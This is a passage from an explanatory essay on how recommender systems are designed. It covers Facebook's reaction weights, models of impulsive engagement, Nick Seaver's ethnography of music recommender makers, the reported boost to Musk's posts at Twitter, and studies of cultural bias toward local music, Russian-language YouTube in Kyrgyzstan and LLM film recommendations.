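Accounts of the later cuts conflict. Techdirt says that Facebook lowered the weight of "angry" to four likes in 2018, while Metz cites an internal note from December 2019 in which all reactions still had the same weight. Both say that Facebook reduced "angry" to zero in the autumn of 2020. Techdirt gives the other new weights as 2 for "love" and "sad" and 1.5 for "haha" and "wow".

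According to Nieman Lab, the company's data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Some of the improvement may have come from reducing the weights of the other reactions at about the same time. Either way, the old setting had made the content worse, apparently without increasing activity.

### When behaviour misleads

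Like the mirror argument, all these formulas assume that behaviour reveals preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that makes this assumption about users for whom it is false. They show that the platform can make those users worse off even if its only aim is to make them happy.

They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

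Their model divides a user into an impulsive part, "system 1", and a considered part, "system 2". Each item in the feed has a probability p of appealing to system 1, in which case the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Until then, each item is worth v to it on average. Every item takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere.

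Without impulse, the average session lasts 1/(1 − q) items, all of them wanted, so a longer session means a happier user. With impulse, the same assumptions give

average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The second term counts the items that the user consumes after she has had enough. Her net benefit is the value of the wanted items minus the cost of all of them:

net benefit = v/(1 − q) − W × [1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)]

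Suppose she wants ten items on average (q = 0.9), each worth 1.5, and her time is worth 1 per item. The platform gradually makes its content harder to resist.

| Chance that an item triggers impulse (p) | Average session, if she opens the app | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 items | −4 |

From the first row to the third, the platform's figures improve while the user's benefit shrinks. In the last row, she foresees that opening the app will leave her worse off, so she stops. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains why some of the heaviest users quit "cold turkey". A company running short A/B tests would have seen only gains until she quit.

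Longer sessions can also benefit the user. If the platform had instead found content she wanted more of, so that she chose all 14 items, her benefit would have been 7. Session length alone can't distinguish that session from the 14-item session worth 1. The effect of a feature such as autoplay therefore depends on the content it delivers.

Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume in their model that the considered preferences are the user's real ones. This is a moral position, and someone who enjoys an idle hour might reject it. Some evidence suggests that the conflict occurs on social media. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users, who were more likely to engage with posts that clashed with their stated values.

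### Choosing weights by theory

If some behaviour is a better guide than other behaviour, a designer could give it more weight. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, asked how much more. They use three properties of each behaviour:

- Value-faithfulness is how much more likely the user is to do it with an item she values than with one she doesn't. If she would like the better of two posts 8% of the time and the worse one 3% of the time, the gap is 5 points.
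- Noise is how much the predictions vary with the data that happened to train the model. Rare behaviours tend to have noisier predictions.
- Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for creators to produce the behaviour artificially. A misleading title easily wins clicks, for instance.

In their model, two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed. The best weight for the user is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by variance, the standard measure of noise. Suppose a like has a gap of 5 points and a variance of 1, while a save has a gap of 6 points and a variance of 3. Their weights are then proportional to 5 ÷ 1 = 5 and 6 ÷ 3 = 2. The designer should give the save less than half the like's weight, even though it is a better sign of value, because the system can't predict it reliably.

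In this model, both producers put the same effort into manipulating the user, so their efforts cancel out and the ranking doesn't change. The user is no worse off, and the best weights for her don't depend on how easily producers can game a behaviour. But the producers have to put in that effort just to keep up, so the best formula for them gives more weight to behaviours that are hard to game.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that manipulation leaves an item's value unchanged. If the parties that complained to Facebook were right, the incentive changed what they wrote and gave their readers a more negative campaign, a case the model doesn't cover.

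Milli and colleagues tested their formula on data from about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. For each month of 2017, they ranked the links that had received at least 100,000 views using three sets of weights: their own, a set based on value-faithfulness alone, and Facebook's, which gave five points for each emoji reaction and one for a like. They calculated the first two sets from the previous month's data. Their own weights produced the most user value. They also put less misinformation and more links to reputable websites at the top than either alternative, although the formula wasn't designed to do so.

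The result for user value depends partly on how they defined it. They assumed that a "love" reaction shows that someone values a link, and scored the other reactions by how closely they correlated with "love". A sober report on a famine might get few loves and still be worth reading. The results for misinformation and website quality are more persuasive, because they rest on separate ratings by fact-checkers and other experts. In all of these tests, they reordered old data using the same ranking for everyone, so the results don't show how users or publishers would have responded.

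### Asking people, and rating the content

A formula can include signals besides engagement. Cunningham and colleagues based their review on a one-day workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Much of what the participants reported is private, so outsiders can't check it, but the review also collects public and leaked results. The review's central measure is retention, meaning how many people keep coming back.

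The participants agreed that ranking by predicted engagement retains more people than a chronological feed does. Many also believed that retention rises further when the formula includes ratings of quality. A quality rating is a score that a post carries for every viewer, such as a classifier's estimate that it is clickbait. Two tests show how the effect can reverse over time:

- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.
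- Facebook removed some quality terms from the formula for a random group of users. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users.

Quality ratings involve more explicit value judgements than engagement weights do, because someone has to decide what makes a post good. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice", and Facebook has paid raters to score posts on whether they inform, connect or entertain.

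Surveys seem to let users make that decision. Platforms ask a small random sample of people about a particular post, such as whether it was worth their time, and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model accounts for around 4% of the variation. Even so, when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

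The designers still choose the question, and answers depend heavily on wording. People who rate posts out of five rarely give less than a four, so YouTube once made most of the answer options superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey made a judgement that staff had already reached look like the users' own.

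Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with retention over the long term, and that others did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence of this.

Users can also give instructions directly, through buttons such as "see less like this". Apart from following accounts, only a few percent of users do so on most platforms. Default settings matter far more. Meta found that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Negative feedback is rare but informative. When Facebook used it to predict which posts a user would dislike, the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%, and "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3%.

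### Moral views, business aims and conveniences

Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed method for calculating the right weights, even for a company that cares only about keeping its users. Finding them by experiment would take many large, long trials, and ordinary usage data mix the effect of a weight with differences between users. Employees therefore choose weights partly by judgement, so their moral views and guesses can affect the result.

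One way to tell these apart is to look at what makes a company change a number. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing its daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it had moved 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and recommended video. Losing users would have been a poor reason to dilute meaningful interaction if the company had valued it for its own sake, so in this case, at least, MSI was serving a business aim. The formula also still includes time. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists how long someone will look at a post among the feed's significant predictions.

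The equal weight for all five emojis looks more like a convenience. Nobody at Facebook seems to have argued that anger was worth as much as love. The company needed a number for a new kind of data, and using the same one for all five was the simplest choice. X's correction for rare actions is also technical, although it appears in the same column of figures as X's preference for conversation between acquaintances.

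In 2021, Facebook made a change that looks more like a moral choice. It stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed. It kept using those predictions for other subjects, so the change reflected a view that politics needs different treatment. But companies also demote content to satisfy advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press, and Facebook was under pressure over politics at the time.

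The decision on "angry" shows that the motives for choosing a weight can be mixed. By 2020 the data scientists had evidence that the reaction was associated with harmful content. The team drafting the new weights considered 0 and 0.5 and chose 0. According to its July 2020 proposal, quoted by Metz, it consulted the communications department about which would be "more externally defendable". The cut turned out not to reduce activity, so Facebook never had to show whether it would have accepted less activity in exchange for a less angry feed.

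## The people who design and tune recommenders

The Facebook documents show how a company reached a few contested decisions. To learn how the makers of recommenders think day to day, a researcher has to spend time among them, which few companies allow. Nick Seaver, an anthropologist at Tufts University, did this in the American music industry between 2011 and 2016, studying the people who build the software that picks the next song on a streaming service.

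He told Mike Sugarman in a podcast interview, *Slaps Roof of Algorithm You Can Fit so Much Taste*, that company lawyers worried about what he might reveal. So he started at research conferences, where he kept meeting the same engineers, and interviewed some of them repeatedly over several years. One eventually invited him into a company he calls Whisper, where he interned for three months. He sat in on meetings, followed the company's chat channels and interviewed as many staff as he could. The names of the company and the people he quotes are pseudonyms.

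Nick Seaver wanted to know how people at music recommendation companies understood music and listeners, because their ideas affect which changes they make next. He didn't try to uncover the secret weights. In *Cracking Algorithmic Recommendation with Nick Seaver*, he told Will Robin (2021) that such details may change by the next day.

### What the makers thought taste was

Seaver expected each technique to rest on a theory of taste. An engineer who believes people like songs for their sound would analyse recordings, and one who believes people copy their friends would look for social-network data. Pandora, an internet radio service, seemed to fit the first pattern because it paid people with musical training to answer several hundred questions about each song.

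Seaver told Tarleton Gillespie (2024) that he asked everyone he interviewed why people like the music they like, and most of them laughed and said something like "Who knows?" They thought the reasons might vary from person to person and from hour to hour, so they built systems that could use any signal that helped, including sound, skipped songs, friends' listening and the listener's location. Seaver calls this approach an "open plan".

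This openness gives a company a reason to collect every signal, since any of them might turn out to matter. It also limits "taste" to what leaves a digital trace. One developer told Seaver that music existed for him "when it's digitized", which leaves out a choir practice or a song in the kitchen. Seaver's doctoral dissertation, *Computing Taste*, argues that theories of taste are embedded in these systems. His later interviews suggest that these theories are mostly loose assumptions like these, which the makers would not have called theories.

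### Avidity

The makers had much firmer ideas about how listeners differ. They sorted people by what Seaver calls avidity, or enthusiasm for music as shown by how much effort someone will put into finding it. "Lean-forward" listeners search, click and skip, while "lean-back" listeners press play and want to be left alone.

Some developers divided listeners more finely. In *How Technology Shapes Our Tastes*, Kommers describes a pyramid with the "musically indifferent" at the bottom, then casual listeners, engaged listeners and, at the top, "musical savants". Each group wanted something different from a recommender. An enthusiast looking for obscure records will put up with some bad suggestions, but an indifferent listener may stop listening. A developer whom Seaver calls Peter said that the "big bucks" were at the bottom, where most people were. Another, "Oliver", disliked what this meant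 for his job: "It's hard to recommend shitty music to people who want shitty music."

The makers were mostly white men, but they thought their enthusiasm for music set them apart from their users. In *Seeing like an infrastructure*, Seaver (2021) argues that sorting people by enthusiasm let the makers claim high cultural status and avoid talking about race or gender. They also had a more principled reason for avoiding these subjects. They saw racial profiling as wrong, and the early promise of collaborative filtering was that it relied on what people liked, whoever they were.

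Avidity also fit the data the makers had. Seaver writes that it is "what users look like when seen through interaction logs". A log records searches, clicks and skips, so an active listener generates many entries and a passive one almost none. Someone who listens to a whole symphony with her eyes shut could look the same in the log as someone who left the radio on and went out. The makers treated having few entries as a sign of low enthusiasm and a reason to encourage more activity, which would give them more data.

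### From accurate predictions to loyal listeners

"Mike" was the chief scientist of a personalised radio company that Seaver calls Willow. He described his job as making sure the music was "awesome", and said of new listeners, "I'm just trying to get you hooked."

Seaver heard this kind of talk often. In *Captivating algorithms* (2018), he connects it to a change in what the industry measured. Recommender researchers had long judged their systems by root mean square error, or RMSE, which measures how far predicted ratings fall from the ratings that people actually give. For n ratings, with predictions p and actual ratings r,

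RMSE = √{[(p1 − r1)² + ... + (pn − rn)²] ÷ n}

Suppose a system predicts 4, 3 and 5 stars for three films, and the viewer gives them 5, 3 and 3. The errors are 1, 0 and 2, their squares add up to 5, and the RMSE is √(5 ÷ 3), or about 1.3 stars.

In 2009 Netflix paid its million-dollar prize to a team that had cut this error by 10%, but it never used the winning program. The program was unwieldy, and Netflix was moving from posting DVDs to streaming video, where it needed subscribers to keep watching. Researchers were also turning away from RMSE because they had found that people rate the same item differently on different occasions, and that beyond a certain point more accurate predictions did not leave users more satisfied.

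The industry turned to what Seaver calls captivation metrics, such as the number of people who use a service each day, the length of their visits and how long they remain subscribers. Engineers treated continued use as evidence of satisfaction. Seaver thinks this helped ease a conflict between developers, who wanted to help listeners, and business staff, who wanted to keep them. If staying means being satisfied, both groups want the same thing. Mike could say that he worked in his listeners' interest and that he wanted them addicted, apparently without seeing a contradiction. But people can keep using a service without being satisfied, like the party guest who keeps eating chips he doesn't want.

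### Judging by ear

*What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* (Seaver, 2018) describes how personal taste, as well as metrics, guided changes to software at Whisper that built an endless playlist from a single song or artist. "Brad", an engineer there, would adjust the weight of a feature such as tempo or popularity, enter some music and listen to what came out. If he liked the result, a teammate tried it, then the rest of the team and their product manager. The new version then went to the whole company and to small groups of users, and finally to everyone. If the test users listened less, the manager could reverse the change.

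Engineers called the first step a "sniff test". It works only with familiar music, since nobody can tell whether a playlist suits an artist they have never heard. Seaver loosely estimated that an engineer might run a hundred such checks for every test with users. In 2014, the main year of his fieldwork, the companies' user researchers mostly worked on things like where to put the buttons. He told Sugarman that he was very confident about that period but didn't know how common the practice still was.

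When Seaver did similar work himself, his background limited what he could judge. At music-technology conferences, he scored how alike two clips sounded so that researchers could compare their programs. He told the musicologist Allison Jerzak that he could easily reject an orchestral recording as a match for a classic rock song. With rap, he knew that regional styles mattered to people who followed the music, but he couldn't hear the differences well enough to score them. A team with the same gap could approve a rap station that its listeners would find badly muddled.

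### From an assumption to a feature

Willow's treatment of new listeners shows how an assumption can become part of a product. Its software normally adapted to individual listeners, using signals such as how often they skipped songs and how far they liked to stray from their original request. New listeners have no such record, which engineers call the cold start problem. For their first week, Willow therefore set its elaborate methods aside and followed Mike's instruction to "Play the hits!"

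He assumed that newcomers would love songs that were already popular and keep coming back for them. The company based a separate rule for the first week on that assumption. A woman who joined Willow to explore Bulgarian folk music would presumably have started with better-known songs too, and her responses to them would have been the first entries in her record.

The reason may also be technical, since popular songs are a sensible guess for someone with no history, and a designer who had never thought of "hooking" anyone might make the same guess. But the designers of Ringo, a music recommender from about 1994, had in mind enthusiasts who would happily rate a long list of artists, and they expected users to put a good deal of work into a profile before the system suggested CDs to buy. Willow's designers imagined a listener who might leave at the first annoyance. The two systems solved the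 same problem differently at least partly because their makers pictured different people. Ringo was also a university project, so it had less to lose if an impatient user gave up.

Some makers worried that the idea of lean-back listeners categorized people too rigidly, since the same person might explore music in the evening and want no interruptions at the gym. They began to speak of lean-back situations instead. According to Seaver, this concern contributed to the industry's interest in "context". Companies then had to find ways of telling whether someone was at the gym, which gave them a reason to collect more data.

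### What fieldwork can prove

Seaver's work is good evidence of what these makers believed and how they made decisions, but it can't show what their systems did to listeners, as he admits. He told Robin that his grant applications had suggested a simple chain in which an engineer's theory shapes the system, the system shapes how people listen, and the theory comes true. In practice, each step can fail. For example, some musicians change their style to suit "the algorithm", but their idea of how it works may have little to do with the software.

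Even the claim that Whisper's playlists reflected its engineers' tastes needs other evidence. Seaver saw engineers choose settings by ear, which shows how their tastes could affect the playlists, but not how much they did. The pseudonyms protect the staff but prevent outsiders from checking Seaver's observations against a real product.

The makers felt only partly in control. They called themselves gardeners, farmers and park rangers. Seaver thinks these metaphors describe the work fairly well, since a gardener makes real choices and is still surprised by what grows, though critics have often read such metaphors as a way to avoid responsibility.

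Seaver's findings may not apply equally to other recommenders. Huang (2024), reviewing the resulting book, notes that it covers only music and doesn't separate the views of chief executives from those of engineers and product managers. Music recommendations are also unusually easy to check by listening. Seaver points out that someone who builds credit scores can't draw on childhood memories of them the way someone who builds music recommenders can draw on memories of music.

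### Makers and users on five values

Interviews with a recommender's makers and users can show whether the two groups mean the same thing by a good recommendation. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed 10 practitioners and 20 users from one large Chinese platform in April and May 2021. The practitioners were six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects. The platform sells local services such as meals, travel and entertainment, and its recommender decides which shops appear first.

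The researchers took a list of values from earlier studies and revised it with two focus groups, then again after the interviews. They dropped user control and autonomy because the people they interviewed said little about them, which left five values.

| Value | Practitioners' emphasis | Users' emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Accuracy, measured in numbers | Their own experience, with more variety |
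| Privacy | Using permitted data and removing identifying details | Data passing between companies, and guesses about their lives |
| Transparency | A short reason beside each recommendation | An explanation when something goes wrong |
| Fairness | The health of the whole platform, including exposure for shops | Paying more than other customers, and inappropriate promotion |
| Trustworthiness | Various efforts to build trust | Poor goods, unreliable recommendations and suspicious ratings |

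The most useful difference between engineers and users was in how they judged quality. Engineers tested a new model on old data by how well it ranked items a user had liked above items she hadn't. They also tested it on live users, and the rates of clicks and purchases decided whether the model was adopted. These averages give every bad recommendation the same weight, but users minded some much more than others. One woman said that she would ignore most mistakes, but that seeing one particular food made her feel so sick that she might eat nothing.

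Both the engineers and the users wanted variety, and some users ranked it above accuracy because they already knew their favourites. The engineers could measure variety roughly by counting categories, and one described a rule that put at least three categories in the top ten. Several users found the resulting lists messy and wanted something new that was still within their interests. Everyone valued novelty, but it had little influence on the product because the engineers had no measure of it that they trusted and left direct improvements for later.

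The engineers said that to protect privacy, they used data only after users had accepted the terms, and removed identifying details first. These steps did not address users' main worries. Some objected to the system guessing facts about them at all, and others distrusted the platform because they had seen other companies share data. After one man left a bad review, the shopkeeper, who knew his location, phoned repeatedly to threaten him.

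The platform tried to be transparent by attaching phrases such as "delicious and hygienic" to its suggestions. Many users had not noticed these phrases or thought them useless. Most didn't much care how the software worked, but some wanted to know which personal data it used, or whether a bad recommendation was a mistake or a deliberate attempt to make money. The practitioners had reasons not to explain everything, since a full explanation could confuse people and one engineer feared that competitors would learn how to beat the company.

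Approaches to fairness also differed by job. Algorithm engineers tended to look at what they could count, such as how often less popular shops appeared, while product managers talked about balancing several interests. This supports Huang's point that "the developers" are not a single group.

The study is small and relies on practitioners at one company describing their own work. Some of the researchers were already collaborating with practitioners in the industry. The study can reveal misunderstandings that a survey might miss, but it cannot show how common they are. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the recommendations were fair or private.

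### When the owner intervenes

Engineers and product managers can usually make only the changes that their superiors allow, and sometimes a superior demands one. The best-known case took place at Twitter in February 2023. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reported it using documents and interviews with people familiar with the events. During the Super Bowl, a post by President Joe Biden received nearly 29 million views. A post by Musk, who owned the company, received about 9.1 million before he deleted it.

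Musk flew back to California that night to question his staff. His cousin James Musk sent engineers an urgent message at 2:36 on Monday morning, and the company put about 80 people on the problem. Musk's deputies had told the engineers they would all lose their jobs if they didn't fix it. The threat was believable because Musk had reportedly fired a senior engineer the week before for telling him that public interest in him was declining.

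By Monday afternoon, Platformer reported, the engineers had exempted Musk's posts from the usual quality filters and from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed, and had multiplied the posts' scores by 1,000. A post that would have scored 0.001 then scores 1 and ranks above Ana's complaint about the bridge, which scores 0.48. After users protested, the company reduced the multiplier but did not remove it.

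Musk called the report "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'*). He said that six months of likes and views, especially in proportion to his followers, showed no abnormal boost, but he acknowledged a bug that had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary posts. The reporters, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, called his claim about their source "completely false" and stood by the article.

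Outside data supports part of the report. *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) describes figures that Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology collected through Twitter's own data service. Musk's views rose by 737% in the hours when the change reportedly took place, and his daily views nearly tripled.

These figures strongly suggest that something unusual happened, but they don't show the cause. Musk posted many replies that day, so the bug he described could have raised his total. A comparison with other large accounts that replied often would help, since a general bug should have raised their views too. The evidence for a special multiplier comes from Platformer's sources and documents, which are more specific than Musk's denial, but outsiders can't inspect them.

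Platformer also reported a technical fault. By some internal estimates, Musk's posts were appearing only about half as often as they should have. Fixing that would have been ordinary maintenance, but adding a multiplier that put his posts above everyone else's went far beyond it.

If Platformer's account is right, the engineers' own values had little to do with the result. An employee told the reporters that Musk had bought the company complaining of manipulation and then manipulated the platform himself. Engineers who may have agreed still built the system because they feared losing their jobs. Someone studying their beliefs about fairness would have predicted a different feed.

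### Makers' culture or commercial pressure

Seaver argues that the makers' culture matters because people choose the data, decide which errors are tolerable and recognise a good result. He cites Conway's Law, an old programmers' saying that software takes the shape of the organisation that makes it. If four groups write a program, it will probably have four parts. He also describes a case from 2015, when Google Photos labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas. Jacky Alciné, a programmer and one of the two people pictured, discovered the label. He and others blamed a lack of diversity in both the training data and the teams. Google removed the label by the next day. Seaver argues that explaining either the failure or the correction requires looking at what the people involved anticipated and noticed.

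On the opposing view, the same commercial pressure would lead most makers to build much the same recommender. In the review *Tailors of taste*, Glen Billesbach criticizes Seaver for reporting makers' beliefs without testing them against "the material realities of capitalism". Sag, in *Book Review*, thinks streaming companies have little reason to offer risky suggestions when familiar songs keep people listening more reliably.

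Netflix's change of goal when it moved to streaming is some of the best evidence for this view, because its engineers' idea of a good film probably did not change at the same time. The Chinese platform provides similar evidence. Its engineers worked in another country and sold meals instead of music, yet they also chose which model to keep based on behaviour that mattered to the business.

Individual employees also face pressure. Investors use captivation metrics to judge start-ups, and many companies display them on screens around the office. If a company also based promotions on those metrics, an engineer who thought longer sessions were bad for listeners would have a personal reason to lengthen them anyway.

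But similar products don't prove that commercial pressure is responsible, because a shared professional culture could produce them too, as Rieder and colleagues' account of inherited techniques suggests. The music engineers attended the same conferences, and many had worked at Last.fm. Popular business books such as *Hooked* taught a common way of thinking about users. Commercial pressure and culture also affect each other. Makers learned to equate satisfaction with retention in an industry that already needed retention.

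Brad's routine shows how commercial pressure and staff taste can both shape one product. The company could reverse his work if people listened less, however much he liked it. But users could only respond to versions that Brad and his colleagues had approved by ear, and if two versions held listeners equally well, the staff could choose by taste. Commercial pressure therefore explains the goal of such a system better than it explains the choice of songs.

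The Musk case fits neither position well. Putting the owner's posts above everyone else's was not an obvious way to make money, and Schiffer said Musk seemed more worried about his declining popularity than about the company's losses. The change also did not come from engineers' shared habits. An owner with enough control can override both the profit motive and those habits, at least until users object.

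Researchers could separate the influence of designers' musical backgrounds from that of commercial pressure more clearly by holding one steady while varying the other. They could give teams with different musical backgrounds the same catalogue, data and retention target, then compare the playlists. They could also give one team two different targets, such as keeping subscribers and introducing people to unfamiliar music, and compare the results. If the first comparison produced nearly identical playlists and the second very different ones, commercial pressure would be the better explanation.

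## Cultural assumptions in data, categories and tests

A recommender can favour one culture over another even if nobody who works on it has that preference. Designers usually rely on existing records of behaviour, existing labels and standard tests, and these suit some groups better than others.

### How a majority taste crowds out a minority's

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to give already popular items more exposure than users' own tastes would justify. In an invented example, a music service has 1,000 listeners who each like ten songs. Nine hundred like the same ten international hits. The other hundred like five of those hits and five songs by local bands. Local songs make up half of this minority's likes but only 5% of all likes (500 out of 10,000).

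If the service recommends the ten best-liked songs to everyone, all ten will be hits, because each hit has at least 900 fans and each local song has 100. If listeners in the minority then take half their music from these recommendations, local songs fall from 50% of their listening to 25%. A model trained on the new listening data will estimate lower demand for local music, although nobody's taste has changed.

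Real recommenders personalise their suggestions, which can weaken this effect. *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) measures how much it weakens under different methods. The study used records of about 12,000 users and 100,000 tracks from Last.fm, a website where people log the music they play. In each of 100 simulated rounds, a model recommended ten tracks to every user, the simulated user accepted one, and the researchers retrained the model on the enlarged record. At the start, 18% of the average user's listening was local, meaning by artists from the user's own country.

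| Method | Change in local share of recommendations | Change in US share |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks for everyone | −47.5% | +15.6% |
| NeuMF (a neural network) | −39.7% | +17.0% |
| MultiVAE (a neural network) | −21.2% | +7.5% |
| BPR (matrix factorisation) | −6.6% | +3.5% |
| LightGCN (a network of users and tracks) | −3.5% | +0.5% |
| ItemKNN (tracks similar to those already played) | +0.4% | +4.8% |

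These changes are relative, so a fall of 47.5% takes local music from 18% of users' original listening to about 9.5% of the final recommendations. All six methods started from the same records, so the records alone can't explain why NeuMF cut local music by 40% and ItemKNN left it almost unchanged.

ItemKNN left the average unchanged because gains for some listeners offset losses for others, but it altered individual users' mix of countries more than any other personalised method. The simulated listeners never searched for a local band or cancelled a subscription, so the figures show the direction of each method's effect but are not a forecast.

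### Whose listening the model learns from

Last.fm appeals to enthusiasts, many of them English-speaking. In *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024) compared its records with those of 10,000 randomly chosen users in each of France, Germany and Brazil from Deezer, a streaming service. French Last.fm users' favourites included Portishead, Radiohead and the Verve, all British bands active in the 1990s. French Deezer users preferred recent releases, many of them French rap. Among Brazilians, local music's share of listening was 2.5 times as high on Deezer as on Last.fm.

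To measure a recommender's effect, the researchers subtracted what people already played from what it suggested:

bias = average over users of (local share of recommendations − local share of listening)

If 40% of the music a Brazilian user listens to is Brazilian, and 50% of the music recommended to her is, she contributes +0.10 to the average. A positive average means the recommender favours local music.

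An earlier study of Last.fm data found that NeuMF favoured foreign music, and Matrosova and colleagues got the same result for all three countries when they repeated its method. But when they trained NeuMF and ItemKNN on Deezer's data in the same way, both favoured local music in all three countries. The tilt towards local music was strongest in Brazil in almost every version of the test, perhaps because many Brazilian users played little else.

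Several of the researchers work for Deezer, which benefits from a finding that recommenders can help local artists. They published their data and code, so others can check their work, but they tested standard research methods rather than Deezer's own recommender.

### Who decides what counts as local

To measure whether a recommender favours local music, researchers have to decide which country each song belongs to. An artist may be born in one country and become famous in another. Matrosova and colleagues used three sets of labels: Deezer's record of where artists come from, its record of where they are mainly active, and MusicBrainz, an open encyclopedia of music. In Germany, the recommender NeuMF favoured local music under Deezer's origin labels but foreign music under its activity labels.

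Songs with a country label made up about 75% of French users' streams, but only 36 to 41% of Brazilian users' streams. According to Deezer's activity labels, Brazilian artists accounted for 48% of Brazilian users' labelled streams and 19% of all their streams. An analyst who drops the unlabelled songs discards most of Brazilian users' listening, and one who counts them as foreign will probably understate how much of it is local.

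Genre labels have similar gaps. The rapper Jul was among the most-streamed artists on Deezer in France, yet MusicBrainz listed no genre for him. A recommender that relied on those labels to find rap would miss him.

Language can cause the same kind of error. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) examined YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, where many parents worry that the site is teaching their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. The researchers ran automated test accounts from inside the country, with Kyrgyz set as the browser's preferred language. Students in Bishkek, the capital, labelled the languages in 10,741 videos by hand because no public software could transcribe spoken Kyrgyz.

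YouTube searches for words that exist only in Kyrgyz returned more videos in Kyrgyz than in any other language. But 52 of the search terms, including "Minecraft" and "Harry Potter", are spelled the same in Kyrgyz and Russian. For these, the odds that a result was in Russian were 4.81 times the odds that it was in Kyrgyz. If 15% of the results were in Kyrgyz, for example, about 46% would be in Russian. A child who types "Minecraft" gets mostly Russian videos without having chosen a language.

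Location made little difference. New accounts in Kochkor, a village in a region where 0.06% of people are native Russian speakers, received at least as many Russian videos as Kyrgyz ones on the home page, much like new accounts in Bishkek. YouTube Kids did not support Kyrgyzstan as a region.

YouTube's recommendations don't favor the language of a former colonial ruler in every country. When Escher and colleagues repeated the test in Algeria, a former French colony, YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran, not videos in French.

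### Prediction from similar people

Most recommenders are built on the assumption that a user will want what similar people want, but designers have to decide where to look for those people. A streaming service can train one model on all its users or a separate model for each country. When Matrosova and colleagues trained an algorithm called NeuMF on all users in the Last.fm data, it favoured foreign music in Germany, but it favoured local music when they trained it only on Germans. Another algorithm, ItemKNN, changed in the opposite direction in Brazil. Training on everyone lets large groups of listeners dominate, while training by country relies on nationality being a good predictor of taste.

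The assumption can also fail someone whose preferences are unusual within her group. Escher and colleagues had some test accounts imitate a Kyrgyz-speaking child by watching ten Kyrgyz children's videos and then browsing. Three other groups watched Russian children's videos, Kyrgyz videos for adults, or Russian videos for adults. Those three groups then mostly received more videos in the language they had watched, but the accounts imitating a Kyrgyz-speaking child were likely to see fewer Kyrgyz videos than a brand-new user would.

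Real children's habits may explain this. In earlier fieldwork with 15 families in Bishkek, 70 of the 74 videos the researchers saw children watch were in Russian. If most children who watch Kyrgyz cartoons go on to Russian ones, a system that predicts from similar viewers will offer Russian videos even to a child who has only ever chosen Kyrgyz ones. The prediction could be right for the average child and still conflict with what this child or her parents want. The test accounts recorded only what YouTube recommended, so they can't confirm this explanation. In the tests, however, sharing a device with an adult reduced the proportion of Russian videos.

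In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) tested how large language models (LLMs) make recommendations for new users with no record of behaviour. They gave Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, a list of 500 highly rated films and asked it to choose 20 for a user with one stated trait or none. They counted the chosen films that came mainly from North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand, and averaged the counts over five runs.

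| Description of the user | Western films |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| "an American" | 94.0% |
| "a German" | 91.3% |
| "a Chinese" | 48.0% |
| "a Japanese" | 22.0% |
| "an African" | 96.0% |

The 91.3% figure alone doesn't show that the model prefers Western films, because a random choice would average 90% if 450 of the 500 films were Western. Comparing users is more informative, since the model chose from the same list each time. It treated a person with no stated background much as it treated a German or an American. People can make a similar assumption. In *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025), Italian listeners contrasted their own music scene with English-American culture, which they regarded as "global".

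The 22% for "a Japanese" may be a mistake of the opposite kind, since plenty of people in Japan like Hollywood films. The figure for "an African" is so odd that Andre and colleagues suspect a quirk of the training data or a misreading. When they added that the user was a fan of action films, the model relied less on the user's identity, and its lists for different groups became more alike.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

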